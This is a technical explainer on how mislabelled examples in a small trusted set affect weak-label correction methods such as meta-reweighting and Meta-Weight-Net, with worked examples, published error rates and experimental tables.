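# How label errors in a trusted set spread when it is used to correct weak labels

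## Trusted sets, weak labels and where trusted labels go wrong

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. Many projects therefore use cheap labels for a large dataset and careful expert labels for a much smaller one. The cheap labels come from a web scraper, a crowd of untrained workers or an older model. Various methods use the small dataset to correct the labels in the large one, and the standard methods assume that the small dataset contains no mistakes.

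Suppose a wildlife survey has photographs that each show a cat, a dog or a fox. Software has labelled one million of them, and a zoologist has labelled another 1,000. The zoologist's photographs are the **trusted set**, which papers also call the gold, meta, clean validation or base set. The million photographs labelled by software are the **pool**, and their labels are weak labels. The **pool noise rate** is the share of pool labels that are wrong before any correction. If it is 30%, the software has mislabelled 300,000 photographs. The **gold error rate**, written ε, is the share of trusted labels that are wrong. If ε is 5%, the zoologist has mislabelled 50 photographs.

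Much of the literature sets ε to zero. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) assume a small, unbiased and clean validation set. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), a theoretical analysis of the same family of methods, still assumes a clean subset.

### Kinds of label noise

Two datasets with the same error rate can contain very different errors. A **transition matrix** records these differences by giving the probability of each label for each true class. The three tables below show what a nominal noise rate of 30% can mean for the survey.

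**Uniform noise** replaces a label at random, with every class equally likely. Papers disagree about whether the true class is among the replacements. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?*, include it, so a photograph picked for corruption can get its old label back. With three classes that happens one time in three, and a nominal 30% leaves only 20% of labels wrong:

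| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Dog | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Fox | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, list a second variant that leaves the true class out. Here 30% does mean 30%:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 15% | 15% |
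| Dog | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Fox | 15% | 15% | 70% |

**Flip noise** sends the errors of each class to one particular other class:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Dog | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Fox | 0% | 30% | 70% |

A variant called "flip2" spreads the errors of each class over two others. With three classes there are only two others, so its table is identical to the second one above. With ten classes and a rate of 30%, flip2 puts 15% on each of two wrong classes, while uniform noise that excludes the true class puts about 3% on each of nine.

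The noise rate at which a wrong label becomes more common than the right one depends on which classes the errors go to. The threshold is 50% for flip noise and two thirds for flip2. For uniform noise over ten classes, it is 90% if the true class is excluded. If the true class is included, the right label remains the most common at any rate below 100%. A method that looks for the most common label can therefore work at a level of uniform noise that would make it fail if the errors were flips.

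Experiments usually use uniform noise as a baseline, but Cordeiro and Carneiro think it is unlikely to match real data. They consider flips between similar classes more realistic, such as trucks labelled as automobiles or deer labelled as horses. Errors in trusted sets also tend to fall between similar classes. A zoologist will probably confuse young foxes with small dogs far more often than with cats.

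### What the methods do with the trusted set

**Reweighting** gives each pool photograph a weight in training. At every training step, the version by Ren and colleagues checks which photographs push the model in a direction that also lowers its loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) on the trusted set. It gives those photographs more weight and gives none to photographs that push the opposite way. This direction comes from the **meta-gradient**, the gradient of the loss on the trusted set.

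**Transition-matrix correction** uses the trusted set to estimate how often each true class receives each weak label. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) train a classifier on the weak labels, then average its predicted probabilities over the trusted foxes to get the fox row of the matrix. They then train a second classifier on the pool, with the matrix inserted between its predictions and the weak labels, so it can learn to predict "fox" even where the software often wrote "dog".

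**Label correction** replaces the weak labels. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019), one model proposes new labels for the pool and a second model trains on them. The trusted set guides both models.

### Why experts get labels wrong

Cordeiro and Carneiro repeat four sources of label error from an earlier survey: too little information in the item (a blurred photograph, say), mistakes by experts, disagreement between experts, and recording accidents such as a misplaced click. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) add two more in *AQuA*: faulty labelling guidelines, and definitions that change after the labelling is finished. Their example is sepsis, whose clinical definition keeps changing, so many annotations in older datasets no longer agree with current guidelines.

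These causes produce different patterns of error. A misplaced click can land on any class, so the resulting noise is close to uniform. When an item is ambiguous, annotators tend to confuse the same two or three classes each time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, found ambiguous items roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled. Part of that association may be built in, because the study derived its measure of ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves. Ambiguity also makes it harder to define an error. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, was designed to separate real mistakes from cases where more than one label is defensible.

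Guidelines produce the most one-sided errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition, with seven annotators they had trained. They had expected to fix the guidelines in advance, but the annotators kept raising questions that the guidelines did not answer (is a toy gun a gun?), and the team revised class names and definitions during the work. A shared table of definitions kept the annotators consistent, but as Volkov and colleagues point out, a wrong definition in such a table carries over to every image of that class. A majority vote among annotators does not correct these errors, because they all follow the same wrong definition.

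The remedy for a wrong label depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes annotators' failure to follow instructions from instructions that do not determine an answer. Feedback or retraining makes sense in the first case, while in the second somebody has to rewrite the instructions. Causes also vary in language model benchmarks, where *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules, errors that benchmark builders had copied unchanged from older datasets, and questions with no single defensible answer.

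### How often experts get labels wrong

Most published error counts are for test sets, but they are still a fair guide to ε because trusted data and test data overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that people gather trusted data to build validation and test sets, and *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019), a widely used reweighting method, takes its 1,000 trusted images from a validation set.

In the primary study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten well-known datasets. They first used an algorithm called confident learning to flag labels that were implausible given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item (or a sample, for the two largest datasets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the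 flags.

| Dataset | Contents | Items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small images, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | images of objects | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 3.90% |
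| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small images, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 50,426,266 | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because, except in ImageNet, the study did not check the labels that the algorithm had passed. For ImageNet, experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%.

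That 20% depends heavily on what counts as an error. Among the unflagged images counted as mislabelled, more than half had a correct label but a second label fitted too. Without such images, the experts' counts give an error rate of roughly 9% for the whole set. Volkov and colleagues, who also accept a label if its object is somewhere in the picture, report about 12%, including 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original labels with two separate human relabellings and got error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images. For a dataset like ImageNet, then, the uncertainty about ε is about as large as ε itself. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and distinct, Guo reports 0.8%, not far from the 2021 figure.

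Text benchmarks also contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report of an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder, expert-level test, and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. All 99 needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not hold for the rest of the exam.

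Consistent errors are also the hardest to count. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compared confident learning with human review. The algorithm estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, while the reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages. The algorithm relies on a model trained on the labels under audit, and that model learns common, consistent mistakes as if they were correct. A team that checks its trusted set with such software will find the scattered errors but miss many of the consistent ones, which do the most damage.

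Taking more time would help the zoologist avoid slips, but it would do much less to resolve ambiguous items and unclear definitions. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. At the experts' pace, one person could label 1,000 photographs in less than 19 hours, which is feasible for most projects. But the experts still disagreed at first on 23% of the images and had to settle them jointly. For a task of moderate difficulty, 5% is a reasonable working figure for ε in a carefully built trusted set. Some trusted sets involve no expert, because an algorithm picks them out of the pool.

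### One trusted label for every thousand in the pool

Fifty wrong labels among a million would hardly matter in an ordinary training set, but they matter much more in the trusted set. The pool is 1,000 times the size of the trusted set, so each trusted label helps to decide an average of about 1,000 pool labels, and the zoologist's 50 mistakes help to decide about 50,000. A trusted label has more influence when more pool photographs resemble its photograph.

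The ratio varies a lot between studies. Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images from online shops, comes with 50,000 human-labelled images, or one for every 20 in the pool. Hendrycks and colleagues use trusted sets of between 0.1% and 25% of all the data, and the smallest of these matches the survey. The number of classes also matters. A thousand trusted photographs give about 333 per class with three classes, but only ten per class with a hundred, so a single wrong label is then a tenth of the trusted labels for its class.

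The effect of the 50 mistakes on the pool depends on which classes they confuse. If they are scattered over all three classes, their effects on the repair differ and the 950 correct labels largely outweigh them. If all 50 are foxes labelled as dogs, about 15% of the trusted foxes carry the same wrong label. If those foxes also look alike, the method gets consistent evidence that foxes of that kind are dogs, with nothing to indicate that the evidence is wrong. The problem is worse if the software makes the same error, because the weak labels then agree with the trusted ones.

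A gold error rate of ε could leave the pool with an error rate below, equal to or above ε. An equal rate would mean that the repair copies the zoologist's habits faithfully, including the mistakes, and 50,000 of the million photographs end up with the wrong label. The rate could be lower if the mistakes cancel out, or higher if, for instance, the kind of fox that the zoologist gets wrong is more common in the pool than in the trusted set. Reweighting and transition-matrix correction leave the weak labels in place, so for these methods we compare ε with the error rate of the finished model's predictions for the pool.

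A repair can leave the pool's error rate above ε and still be useful. If the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 12%, the final rate is more than double the zoologist's, but the method has removed most of the software's mistakes. The practical limit is the **breakdown rate**, the gold error rate at which a method stops improving on training with the uncorrected pool.

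## Reweighting: how a wrong trusted label changes the weights of pool examples

Reweighting leaves the software's labels in place, so a wrong trusted label can only change how much each pool photograph counts. If the zoologist has labelled a young fox as a dog, the mistake can add weight to foxes that the software also labelled as dogs, and take weight from foxes with correct labels. If the software never confuses foxes with dogs, there is little for the mistake to add weight to. Label correction doesn't have this limit, because it can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

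### One step of meta-reweighting

A model trains on small batches of photographs, and the method of Ren and colleagues computes new weights for every batch. One step goes as follows:

1. **Trial update.** The algorithm draws a batch of pool photographs and a batch of trusted ones. It works out how the model's parameters would move if it trained on the pool batch, leaving the weight of each photograph as a variable.
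2. **Trusted loss.** It computes the loss of this trial model on the trusted batch.
3. **Gradient for each weight.** It differentiates the trusted loss with respect to the weight of each pool photograph. The result shows whether a little more weight on that photograph would raise or lower the trusted loss.
4. **New weights.** A photograph that would lower the trusted loss gets a weight in proportion to the reduction, and the others get zero. The algorithm then scales the weights so that they add up to one.
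5. **Real update.** The algorithm discards the trial model and trains the original one on the pool batch with the new weights.

Reweighting takes about three times as long as ordinary training. The weights reset to zero in every batch, so a photograph's earlier weights don't affect its next one.

The third step has a simple form. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on pool photograph i, and G for the meta-gradient, averaged over the trusted batch. A small increase in the weight of photograph i moves the trial parameters a little way along −gᵢ. This changes the trusted loss in proportion to −G·gᵢ, where the dot product G·gᵢ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. The rule for the weights is therefore:

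weight of photograph i ∝ max(0, G·gᵢ)

If four pool photographs have dot products of 6, 2, −1 and −3, their weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

The trusted labels enter this formula only through G. Ghosh and Lan point out that wrong trusted labels change the average meta-gradient but not the gradients of the pool photographs. In a trusted batch of 100, one wrong label makes one of the 100 averaged gradients wrong. That gradient can still contribute much more than 1% of G, because photographs whose labels the model predicts badly have larger gradients.

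A wrong label also affects some pool photographs more than others. For a simple layered network, Ren and colleagues split the dot product into two factors at each layer. One factor measures how similar the two photographs' representations are at that layer, and the other measures how similar their error signals are. Labelling the trusted fox as a dog doesn't change the first factor but tends to reverse the sign of the second. The mistake therefore changes the weights most for pool photographs that resemble the fox. It raises the weights of those labelled "dog" and lowers the weights of those labelled "fox".

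One of those photographs may be the trusted fox photograph itself. Ren and colleagues assume that the pool contains the trusted set, and suggest adding the trusted set if it is missing. Because a gradient always points in the same direction as itself, a mislabelled trusted photograph helps raise its own weight.

Their convergence proof shows that the trusted loss never rises during training, provided that the learning rate is small enough and every step uses the whole trusted set. The proof doesn't require the trusted labels to be correct, so it offers no protection against errors in them. If the zoologist has mislabeled 50 photographs, the loss that is guaranteed not to rise includes a penalty for classifying those photographs correctly.

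How much the trusted set matters in the first place depends on the noise in the pool. Ren and colleagues included a baseline that gave photographs random weights and ignored the trusted set. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise of two kinds, using correct trusted labels for their own method:

| Pool noise | Ordinary training | Random weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68.0% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
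| All errors go to one class | 59.5% | 69.5% | 86.7% |

Under uniform noise, random weights produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. An experiment with a uniformly noisy pool could therefore make reweighting seem tolerant of wrong trusted labels simply because those labels had little effect. The second kind of noise is a much better test of that tolerance.

### One weight per photograph or one curve for all

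The method of Ren and colleagues sets a separate weight for each photograph. *Meta-Weight-Net* instead computes all the weights with one function whose only input is the photograph's current loss, so any two photographs in the pool with the same loss get the same weight. The function is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, or about 300 adjustable numbers, and its output lies between 0 and 1.

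The meta-gradient now adjusts the curve. The update tends to raise the curve at a pool photograph's loss if that photograph's gradient agrees with G, and to lower it if they disagree. With 40% uniform noise in the pool and correct trusted labels, the learned curve fell as the loss increased, so photographs with a high loss got little weight. On Clothing1M, the real shop data, the curve rose at first and then fell, so moderately hard photographs got the most weight.

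Because such a curve sets weights by loss alone, it cannot change the weights of only the examples near one wrong trusted label. A pool fox labelled as a dog and a pool cat labelled as a fox must get the same weight if both have a loss of 3. If the zoologist's mislabelled fox pushes the curve up at that loss, both photographs get more weight, and so does every other pool example with the same loss. The correct trusted labels push the same part of the curve down. The influence of one mistake is therefore spread thinly over the pool, and a few scattered mistakes should change the curve very little.

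The same restriction limits what correct trusted labels can fix. Suppose the model has already learned from the software's labels that young foxes are dogs. The mislabelled young foxes then have a low loss and the correctly labelled ones a high loss, so a curve that falls as the loss rises gives more weight to the wrong labels. The trusted set can flatten or reverse the curve, but the change applies to every kind of animal. *CMW-Net* (2022), a successor, makes the weighting depend on the class as well, which loosens the restriction without giving each photograph its own weight.

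Ghosh and Lan measured how well Meta-Weight-Net's weights separate correct pool labels from wrong ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label gets more weight than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect separation scores 1 and random weights score 0.5. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the usual cross-entropy loss on the trusted set:

| Noise | AUC, correct trusted labels | AUC, noisy trusted labels |
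|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 40% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Uniform, 60% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Flip, 15% | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Flip, 30% | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Uniform errors in the trusted set did little harm to the weights, even at a nominal 60%. Flips did much more harm, and at 15% wrong pool labels usually got more weight than correct ones. The share of wrong labels alone does not explain this reversal, because the AUC was nearer to 0.5 at 30% than at 15%. The reversal did not ruin the classifier, whose accuracy changed much less than the weights of the pool examples did.

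### Three phases with correct trusted labels

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* follows the weights of pool examples throughout training. Its theory covers an idealised case with two classes, in our example foxes (+1) and dogs (−1), and a very wide network whose predictions all start at zero. The **residual** of a photograph is the model's prediction minus the label, so a photograph labelled "fox" starts with a residual of −1 and one labelled "dog" with a residual of +1.

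Unlike in the method of Ren and colleagues, each weight carries over from step to step and stays between 0 and 1. The weight of a pool photograph changes at each step by approximately:

c × (its own residual) × (sum over trusted photographs of similarity × residual)

Here c is a positive constant. The similarity of two photographs is the dot product of the gradients of the model's outputs for them. It measures how much training on one photograph would change the prediction for the other. The theory assumes that similarity is positive for two photographs of the same class and negative for two of different classes.

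For a fox photograph in the pool, every trusted photograph adds a negative term to the sum. Trusted foxes have a positive similarity to it and a negative residual, while trusted dogs have a negative similarity and a positive residual. If the pool fox is labeled "fox", its own residual is also negative, so multiplying it by the sum gives a positive number and its weight rises. If it is labeled "dog", its residual is positive and its weight falls.

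Training then passes through three phases:

- In the **alignment phase**, the weights of correctly labelled pool photographs climb to 1 and those of mislabelled ones drop to 0. More trusted photographs make this phase shorter, as does a clearer difference in similarity between the classes.
- In the **filtering phase**, the weights stay at 1 and 0 while the model learns from the correct labels. Its predictions for the trusted photographs approach their labels, so the trusted residuals shrink.
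- In the **post-filtering phase**, the trusted residuals are so small that approximation errors swamp the vote. Mislabelled photographs can regain weight, and the theory no longer guarantees that the method filters them out.

The proof needs a small learning rate for the model and a step size for the weights that grows as the learning rate shrinks. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights went through all three phases. Late in training, the weights of the mislabelled digits drifted slightly away from zero.

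### Adding wrong trusted labels

The following deduction extends the paper's formula to wrong trusted labels. It does not appear in the paper and was not tested there, and the numbers are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

At the start of training, every residual is the label with its sign reversed, so a wrong trusted label adds a term of the usual size but the wrong sign to the sum. If a share ε of the trusted labels is wrong, and the wrong ones are no more similar to the pool photograph than the others, the sum is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε times what it would be with correct labels. It keeps the right sign as long as ε is below 0.5.

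When ε is 5%, the factor is 0.9, so the zoologist's 1,000 labels have the same effect as 900 correct ones, and the alignment phase takes about 11% longer. When ε is 40%, the phase takes five times as long, but the weights still move in the right direction.

A theorem by Ghosh and Lan supports this factor. They prove that if the trusted loss is the mean absolute error, uniform noise at a nominal rate of η multiplies the expected meta-gradient by 1 − η. Their uniform noise can replace a label with the true class, so with two classes only half of the replaced labels are wrong. This means η = 2ε, so their factor is also 1 − 2ε.

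The early signal is less reliable if the errors are one-sided. Real similarities between classes need not be negative. The theory allows for this by letting every similarity include the same constant, provided that the trusted residuals average nearly zero. They do at the start if the trusted set has equal numbers of foxes and dogs, and scattered errors in both directions roughly preserve the balance. But if 5% of the trusted photographs are foxes labelled as dogs, the average residual is +0.1. If the constant is positive, every pool photograph labelled "dog" then gets a small push upwards and every one labelled "fox" a small push downwards, whether or not it resembles the foxes that the zoologist mislabelled.

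Later in training, the trusted labels no longer affect the weights equally. The model learns mostly from correct pool labels, so its predictions move towards the true classes. The residuals of the correct trusted labels shrink towards zero, while those of the wrong ones grow. Suppose five of 100 trusted photographs are mislabelled, and the model gives the true class of each photograph a probability of 98%. With cross-entropy, the size of a residual is the gap between the probability of the labelled class and 1. The 95 correct labels have residuals of 0.02, which add up to 1.9. The five wrong labels have residuals of 0.98, which add up to 4.9, so together they now affect the weights more than the 95 correct labels do.

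The sum changes sign when the model's predicted probability for the true class reaches 1 − ε (1 − 2ε on the scale from −1 to +1). From then on, the formula restores weight to pool photographs that resemble the mislabelled trusted ones and have the same wrong label. Wrong trusted labels end the filtering phase sooner and reverse the signal, which would only fade if the trusted labels were correct.

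### Five trusted neighbours

Suppose the pool contains a photograph of a young fox that the software labelled as a dog. Five trusted photographs, all of young foxes, each have a similarity of 1 to it. The rest of the trusted set is too different to affect its weight, and the model makes the same prediction for all young foxes. The zoologist has labelled four of the five correctly and one as a dog.

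| Prediction for young foxes | Four correct labels | One wrong label | Sum | Residual of the pool fox | Change in its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | −4.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.3 | −2.8 | +1.3 | −1.5 | +1.3 | −1.95 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +1.9 | +2.85 |

The last column leaves out the constant c. With five correct labels, the change at the start would have been −5. The wrong label reduces it to 60% of that, which matches the factor 1 − 2ε for an ε of 20%. The mislabelled pool fox loses weight until the prediction reaches 0.6, and then gains it. A young fox that the software labelled correctly gains weight up to that point and then loses it. At a prediction of 0.9, however, the residual of the correctly labelled fox is only −0.1, so its weight falls 19 times more slowly than the mislabelled fox's weight rises.

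The wrong labels stop regaining weight before the model calls young foxes dogs. As their weight rises, they lower the prediction, and once it drops below 0.6, the four correct trusted labels have the majority again. The prediction should settle near 0.6, where the "dog" labels carry 20% of the weight among young foxes, the same as the zoologist's error rate for them. If the software mislabelled 30% of the young foxes and the correct labels keep their full weight, the wrong ones get back to an average weight of 0.58. With an ε of 5%, they would get back to only 0.12. A prediction of 0.6 still means "fox", so the model classifies these photographs correctly.

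This depends on the model treating all young foxes alike. A large network can learn a separate answer for the few foxes that most resemble the mislabelled one. The mislabelled fox may be the only trusted example similar enough to affect what the model learns about them, so the model could learn to call them dogs.

Suppose that three of the five trusted foxes have the label "dog". At the start, the two correct labels contribute −2 and the three wrong ones +3, for a sum of +1. From the first step, reweighting raises the weight of the mislabelled pool fox and lowers the weights of young foxes with correct labels. The prediction should settle at about −0.2, which means "dog". The repaired model therefore gets all of these foxes wrong, although the software had labelled 70% of them correctly.

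If the zoologist's errors are scattered at random and ε is 5%, about 23% of groups of five contain at least one wrong label, but only about one group in 860 contains three or more. When ε is 20%, about one group in 17 contains three or more. These odds don't hold if the zoologist tends to mislabel one kind of fox, such as young ones. Three errors in a group of five young foxes are then quite likely, even if ε is low.

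### When to stop training

The deduction implies that, for a group of photographs with a minority of wrong trusted labels, it is better to stop early, before the sum changes sign. The sign changes when the model gives the true class a probability of 95% if ε is 5%, or 80% if ε is 20%. If the gap between the prediction and the true class shrinks by the same fraction at every step, the reversal takes about 2.5 times as many steps when ε is 5% as when it is 20%. If most of the trusted neighbours are mislabelled, no stopping point gives good weights, because the signal has the wrong sign from the start.

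Published evidence on early stopping is mixed, and it comes from trusted sets with correct labels. Ren and colleagues found early stopping unnecessary for their method, which stayed accurate to the end of training while their baselines lost accuracy. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* reports severe overfitting for Meta-Weight-Net. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of pool labels replaced by a random wrong class, accuracy fell from 91.2% at the best epoch to 85.8% at the last (an epoch is one pass through the pool). With 50% replaced, it fell from 85.6% to 74.5%. The original Meta-Weight-Net experiments may have looked better because training was shorter. It ended after 40 or 60 epochs, whereas in the later comparison the learning rate was still being lowered at epoch 100.

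Wrong trusted labels should make late training even riskier and make it harder to choose when to stop. In the example with one wrong neighbour, the trusted loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.6, so its minimum marks the reversal. A real pool has many such groups, and the model may learn to recognise adult foxes long before young ones. The weights for adult foxes can then start to get worse while those for young foxes are still improving. The trusted loss cannot show this because it averages over all the groups. A more direct warning sign is a renewed rise in the weights of pool photographs whose labels the model contradicts. One could then freeze the weights and continue training the model, though this is untested.

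Not every method has a good early period. Ghosh and Lan report the best AUC that each Meta-Weight-Net run reached at any time, and with 15% flip noise in the trusted set, this was only 0.27. The two-class formula predicts useful early weights at that error rate, so it evidently does not apply to a single curve for ten classes.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* proposes a replacement for the weight update that might avoid the late reversal. It compares the features that the network extracts from each photograph and checks whether the pool label and the trusted label agree. Because it doesn't use residuals, a correct trusted label still counts after the model has learned it. Four correct neighbours therefore continue to outvote one wrong one, though three wrong neighbours would still outvote two correct ones. The paper tested this update only with correct trusted labels, where it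 reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, about one point above Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch.

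## Experiments with mislabelled trusted sets in reweighting

Two studies put wrong labels into the trusted set of Meta-Weight-Net, which sets each example's weight from one learned curve, and measured the final classifier's accuracy. Ghosh and Lan applied uniform noise at a nominal 60% to the trusted labels, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two points. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, made only 20% of the trusted labels wrong, but accuracy fell by more than nine points.

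### The same noise in the pool and the trusted set

Ghosh and Lan corrupted the labels of 1,000 trusted images with the same kind and rate of noise as the labels in the pool. Each run lasted 120 epochs, with batches of 100 pool images and 100 trusted images. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

The experiments compared three versions of the method. The first has correct trusted labels and computes the trusted loss with cross-entropy, as in the original. The other two have noisy trusted labels. One of them keeps cross-entropy, and the other replaces it with the **mean absolute error**, which adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label. In all three versions, the classifier still trains on the pool with cross-entropy.

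| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Correct trusted labels | Noisy, cross-entropy | Noisy, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | 68.07% | 90.35% | 88.80% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 60% | 55.12% | 86.52% | 84.26% | 86.31% |
| CIFAR-10, flip2 20% | 76.83% | 90.28% | 90.67% | 89.78% |
| CIFAR-10, flip2 40% | 70.77% | 87.04% | 87.92% | 85.38% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | 51.11% | 70.39% | 62.95% | 70.76% |
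| CIFAR-100, uniform 60% | 30.92% | 63.29% | 55.75% | 63.79% |
| CIFAR-100, flip2 20% | 50.86% | 64.01% | 63.69% | 65.46% |
| CIFAR-100, flip2 40% | 43.01% | 57.38% | 56.46% | 57.41% |

The uniform and flip2 rows come from different networks, so their accuracies are not comparable. Uniform noise can assign a label its true class, so a nominal noise rate of 40% leaves 36% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on CIFAR-100.

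On CIFAR-10, uniform errors in the trusted set lowered accuracy by 1.6 points at 40% and 2.3 points at 60%. These losses are about 7% of the method's gain over ordinary training. With flip2 noise, accuracy was slightly higher with the noisy trusted set than with the correct one, by at most 0.9 points. That is about the same as the standard deviation between runs with correct labels, so the difference is probably due to chance.

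Errors in the trusted set did more harm on CIFAR-100. Uniform noise in the trusted set reduced the gain by about 7.5 points at either rate, which is 39% of the gain at 40% noise and 23% at 60%. Switching to the absolute error reversed the whole drop. Flip2 noise reduced the gain by less than a point.

Ghosh and Lan also tried 70% uniform noise. At that rate, the absolute error beat cross-entropy by about 15 points on CIFAR-10 but by only about 1.5 on CIFAR-100, the opposite of the pattern at lower rates. They don't explain the reversal, and they may have swapped the two datasets in their text.

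Meta-Weight-Net with cross-entropy and noisy trusted labels beat the published results of Ren and colleagues' method with correct trusted labels in every noisy condition in the table. On CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, it scored 55.75%, compared with 48.15% for their method. The choice of method seems to have mattered more here than the purity of the trusted set. But Ghosh and Lan copied the results for competing methods and ordinary training from the original Meta-Weight-Net paper, while they trained their own versions with a smaller learning rate. That change improved the results slightly, so the weights don't account for all of the advantage.

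### Why the absolute error withstands uniform noise

Ghosh and Lan prove that uniform noise doesn't change the expected direction of the meta-gradient if the loss on the trusted set is **symmetric**. A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to the same constant for any prediction.

Take a trusted photograph whose true class is y, and write ℓ(c) for the loss when its label is c. Uniform noise at a nominal rate η leaves the label alone with probability 1 − η. Otherwise it picks one of the K classes at random, possibly y again. The expected loss is therefore:

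(1 − η) × ℓ(y) + (η/K) × [ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(K)]

With a symmetric loss, the sum in brackets is the same whatever the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. The expected gradient is then 1 − η times the gradient for the correct label, so it is shorter but points the same way. Since this holds for every trusted photograph, it also holds for their average, the meta-gradient. The argument doesn't use the pool labels, so the pool can contain any kind of noise.

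The absolute error is symmetric. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of p, the gap for that class is 1 − p and the gaps for the other classes add up to another 1 − p. The loss is 2(1 − p), and over all K possible labels this adds up to 2K − 2. For the wildlife survey, with three classes, the sum is always 4. Cross-entropy has no such constant:

| Predicted cat, dog, fox | Loss function | If labelled cat | If labelled dog | If labelled fox | Sum |
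|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | Absolute error | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | Absolute error | 1.90 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 4.02 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | Cross-entropy | 3.00 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 5.12 |

The cross-entropy sum grows as the model becomes more confident. Uniform noise therefore pulls predictions towards equal probabilities without favouring any particular wrong class. At a nominal noise rate of 30%, the expected trusted loss for a fox is lowest when the model predicts "fox" with a probability of 80% rather than 100%.

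Ghosh and Lan suspect that this pull is weak in Meta-Weight-Net because the weighting curve is such a simple network. Their results on CIFAR-10 fit that explanation, but those on CIFAR-100 don't. The cross-entropy loss is a more likely cause of the damage on CIFAR-100 than the shortage of labels, even though a trusted set of 1,000 has only ten images per class. The version with the absolute error had just as few labels and just as much noise, yet showed no damage.

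The absolute error should also prevent the late reversal described in the previous section, although Ghosh and Lan do not make this point. In that section's cross-entropy example, five wrong labels outweighed 95 correct ones once the model gave each true class a probability of 98%. With two classes and the absolute error, each label, right or wrong, pushes on the model's output with a strength of 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. The correct labels contribute 3.7 in total and the wrong ones 0.2, and this ratio of 19 to 1 stays the same however confident the model becomes.

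However, with the absolute error, a label to which the model assigns very low probability hardly affects training, even if the label is correct and the model is wrong. This is one reason deep networks are hard to train with it. Ghosh and Lan avoid most of the difficulty by using the absolute error only to train the weighting curve.

### Expected gradients and actual trusted sets

The theorem holds in expectation, so individual batches will deviate from it. Ghosh and Lan show that uniform noise adds at most 2ηρ²/m to the variance of the meta-gradient, where η is the noise rate, m is the number of trusted images in a batch and ρ is an upper limit on the length of a gradient. With 40% noise, this limit is 0.008ρ² for a batch of 100 and 0.08ρ² for a batch of ten.

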